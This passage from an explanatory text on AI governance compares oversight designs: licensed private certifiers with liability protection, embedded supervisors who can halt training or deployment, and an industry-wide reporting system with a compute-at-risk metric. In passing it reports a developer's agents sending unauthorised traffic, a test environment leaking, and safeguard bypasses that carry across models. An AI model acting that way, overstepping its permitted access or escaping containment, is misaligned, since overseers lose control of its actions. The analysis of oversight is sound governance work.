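Agencies sometimes fail to use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years. FINMA used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An agency may also leave too much of the checking to the company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI agency that lacked experts would face pressure to leave the checking to companies too.

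### Licensed private bodies

Ball would let a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, they could not be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. It probably would not have protected OpenAI from claims over the July attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

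The protection is meant to persuade developers to join. Ball argues that nobody can sue a telephone company for fraud that a customer commits by phone, and that without the protection, courts would write safety standards one lawsuit at a time. Ball also prefers to regulate whole companies because developers update their models almost weekly, so a rule for one version soon goes out of date.

The comparison with telephones is only partly convincing, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while a telephone company can hardly stop callers from planning a crime. A certified developer that is protected from lawsuits also has less reason to do more than its certifier requires. Ball offers a narrower version that would protect developers only from lawsuits over harm below some amount, such as $500 million of property damage. Developers would still have a reason to worry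 about the worst misuse.

Competition between private bodies could produce better methods of testing, but developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball's answer is that all of a body's clients lose their protection if the commission revokes its licence. Suppose a lenient body saves each client 1 unit a year, losing protection costs a client 5 units, and each client has a 5 per cent chance a year of a failure that leads the commission to revoke the licence. With four clients, the chance that they all lose their protection in a given year is 19 per cent, so each client's expected loss is 0.9 units, which is still less than the saving. With five, the chance is 23 per cent and the expected loss is 1.1 units, so the lenient body is no longer worth using.

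The threat would keep some developers away from a lenient body, but in this example four of the seven could still use one. The threat could also become less believable as more developers use the same body. If all seven did, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to do it.

Many people with the right expertise will come from the developers and may still own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. These rules would reduce individuals' conflicts of interest, but a body that depends on its clients' fees would still have a reason to please them.

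### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can see what a yearly auditor misses, such as how a developer uses a model before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Someone whose only job was to follow up such signs might have recognised that significance sooner, although access alone would not guarantee it.

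Bank supervisors inspired Amodei's plan, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the plan lacks three features of bank supervision. A bank does not pay its supervisor directly, so it cannot stop the supervisor's pay. The supervisor can escalate a concern from a question to a warning to an order. The supervisor can also act, for example by freezing a product, whereas an evaluator who can only look and publish is closer to an auditor.

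The proposal would turn the evaluators into supervisors, paid from a common fund managed by an independent body. A supervisor could stop a developer from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a test environment. The developer could not dismiss the supervisor. Supervisors would still depend on the developer for access. They might also want to work there later, so the proposal includes a waiting period before they could take such a job.

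Funding this independently is hard. The plan for the independent body caps each contribution at 20 per cent of its budget, so it needs at least five contributors. If our seven developers paid in proportion to their computing power, the cap would reduce A's share from 30 to 20 per cent. D, E, F and G would make up the difference, with F's share rising from 5 to 6.7 per cent. The plan also allows investors to contribute, but they too gain when developers move fast.

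The power to stop a developer would come from a contract, and a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision needs a law. Until then, they would have the contract take effect only once a set number of developers had signed. Developer A would then avoid the risk of being bound alone, which is why one-sided restraint fails in the payoff table. But if the contract required all seven signatures, any one developer could block it by refusing to sign.

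One proposed first step, which a developer can take alone, is to publish who can stop its work, how long each new model took to build, and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose developer D builds a model every four months, while a team that checks one model at a time needs six months for each. After two years, D has built six models and the team has checked three. Neither time shows that a model is safe, and D could shorten the check by narrowing its scope, but outsiders could still see from a growing backlog that checking was falling behind.

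Rosenbacke and colleagues support their design with a list of 50 older ways of checking power, such as referees and juries. They chose the examples to illustrate the idea and concede that the list is not evidence that the same methods will work for AI. Three of the researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in developers keeping the records that the group recommends.

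### Watching the industry as a whole

An evaluator inside one developer may not see a weakness that several developers share. If one developer finds a way to bypass its own model's safeguards, the same method may work on its competitors' models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for such risks, based on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The system covers models that developers use internally, often before releasing them.

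Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearing house, which would pass each report to a group of specialists, for example in cybersecurity or model theft, with a response planned in advance. These groups would be independent of the developers, although the developers' technical staff would take turns serving on them and step aside when their own employer was involved.

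Mehta would also make stronger safeguards compulsory for riskier models, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. One measure of the possible damage is

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

where ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk, *C* is the computing power used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of users and computers it could affect. Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1.

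Suppose a model in a sealed test environment has a *C* of 200, an *A* of 0.9 and an *R* of 0.02, for a score of 3.6. If the environment leaks and the model's real reach is 0.5, the score should have been 90, 25 times as high. The Hugging Face attack shows that this kind of mistake can happen. Mehta would set a minimum value for the reach of highly capable models. A minimum of 0.1 would raise the first score to 18, which is still far below 90 if the seal fails.

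A second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and weights each hour by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour with only its public interface. A fully independent team would therefore need 1,000 hours on the public interface to reach 200 weighted hours, while a team with full access but half the independence would need 400. The weighting makes it harder to satisfy the rule with superficial tests, but a developer could still repeat easy ones, so Mehta would discount duplicated work. A third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

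Safeguards would tighten when capabilities across the industry grew unusually fast, somewhat like an adaptive cap. Mehta has not calibrated the measures on real developers, and the weights are only illustrative. Such a system can also change with politics, as it has in banking. In 2023, US officials tightened their process for identifying institutions that could endanger the financial system, then in 2026 they proposed reversing part of the change.

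The system would start as a voluntary pilot, because neither US agency that Mehta suggests has the authority to demand reports. If only A, B and C took part, the clearing house would cover 70 per cent of the seven developers' computing power. It could warn those three about a weakness they shared, but it might not learn that D had discovered it months earlier.
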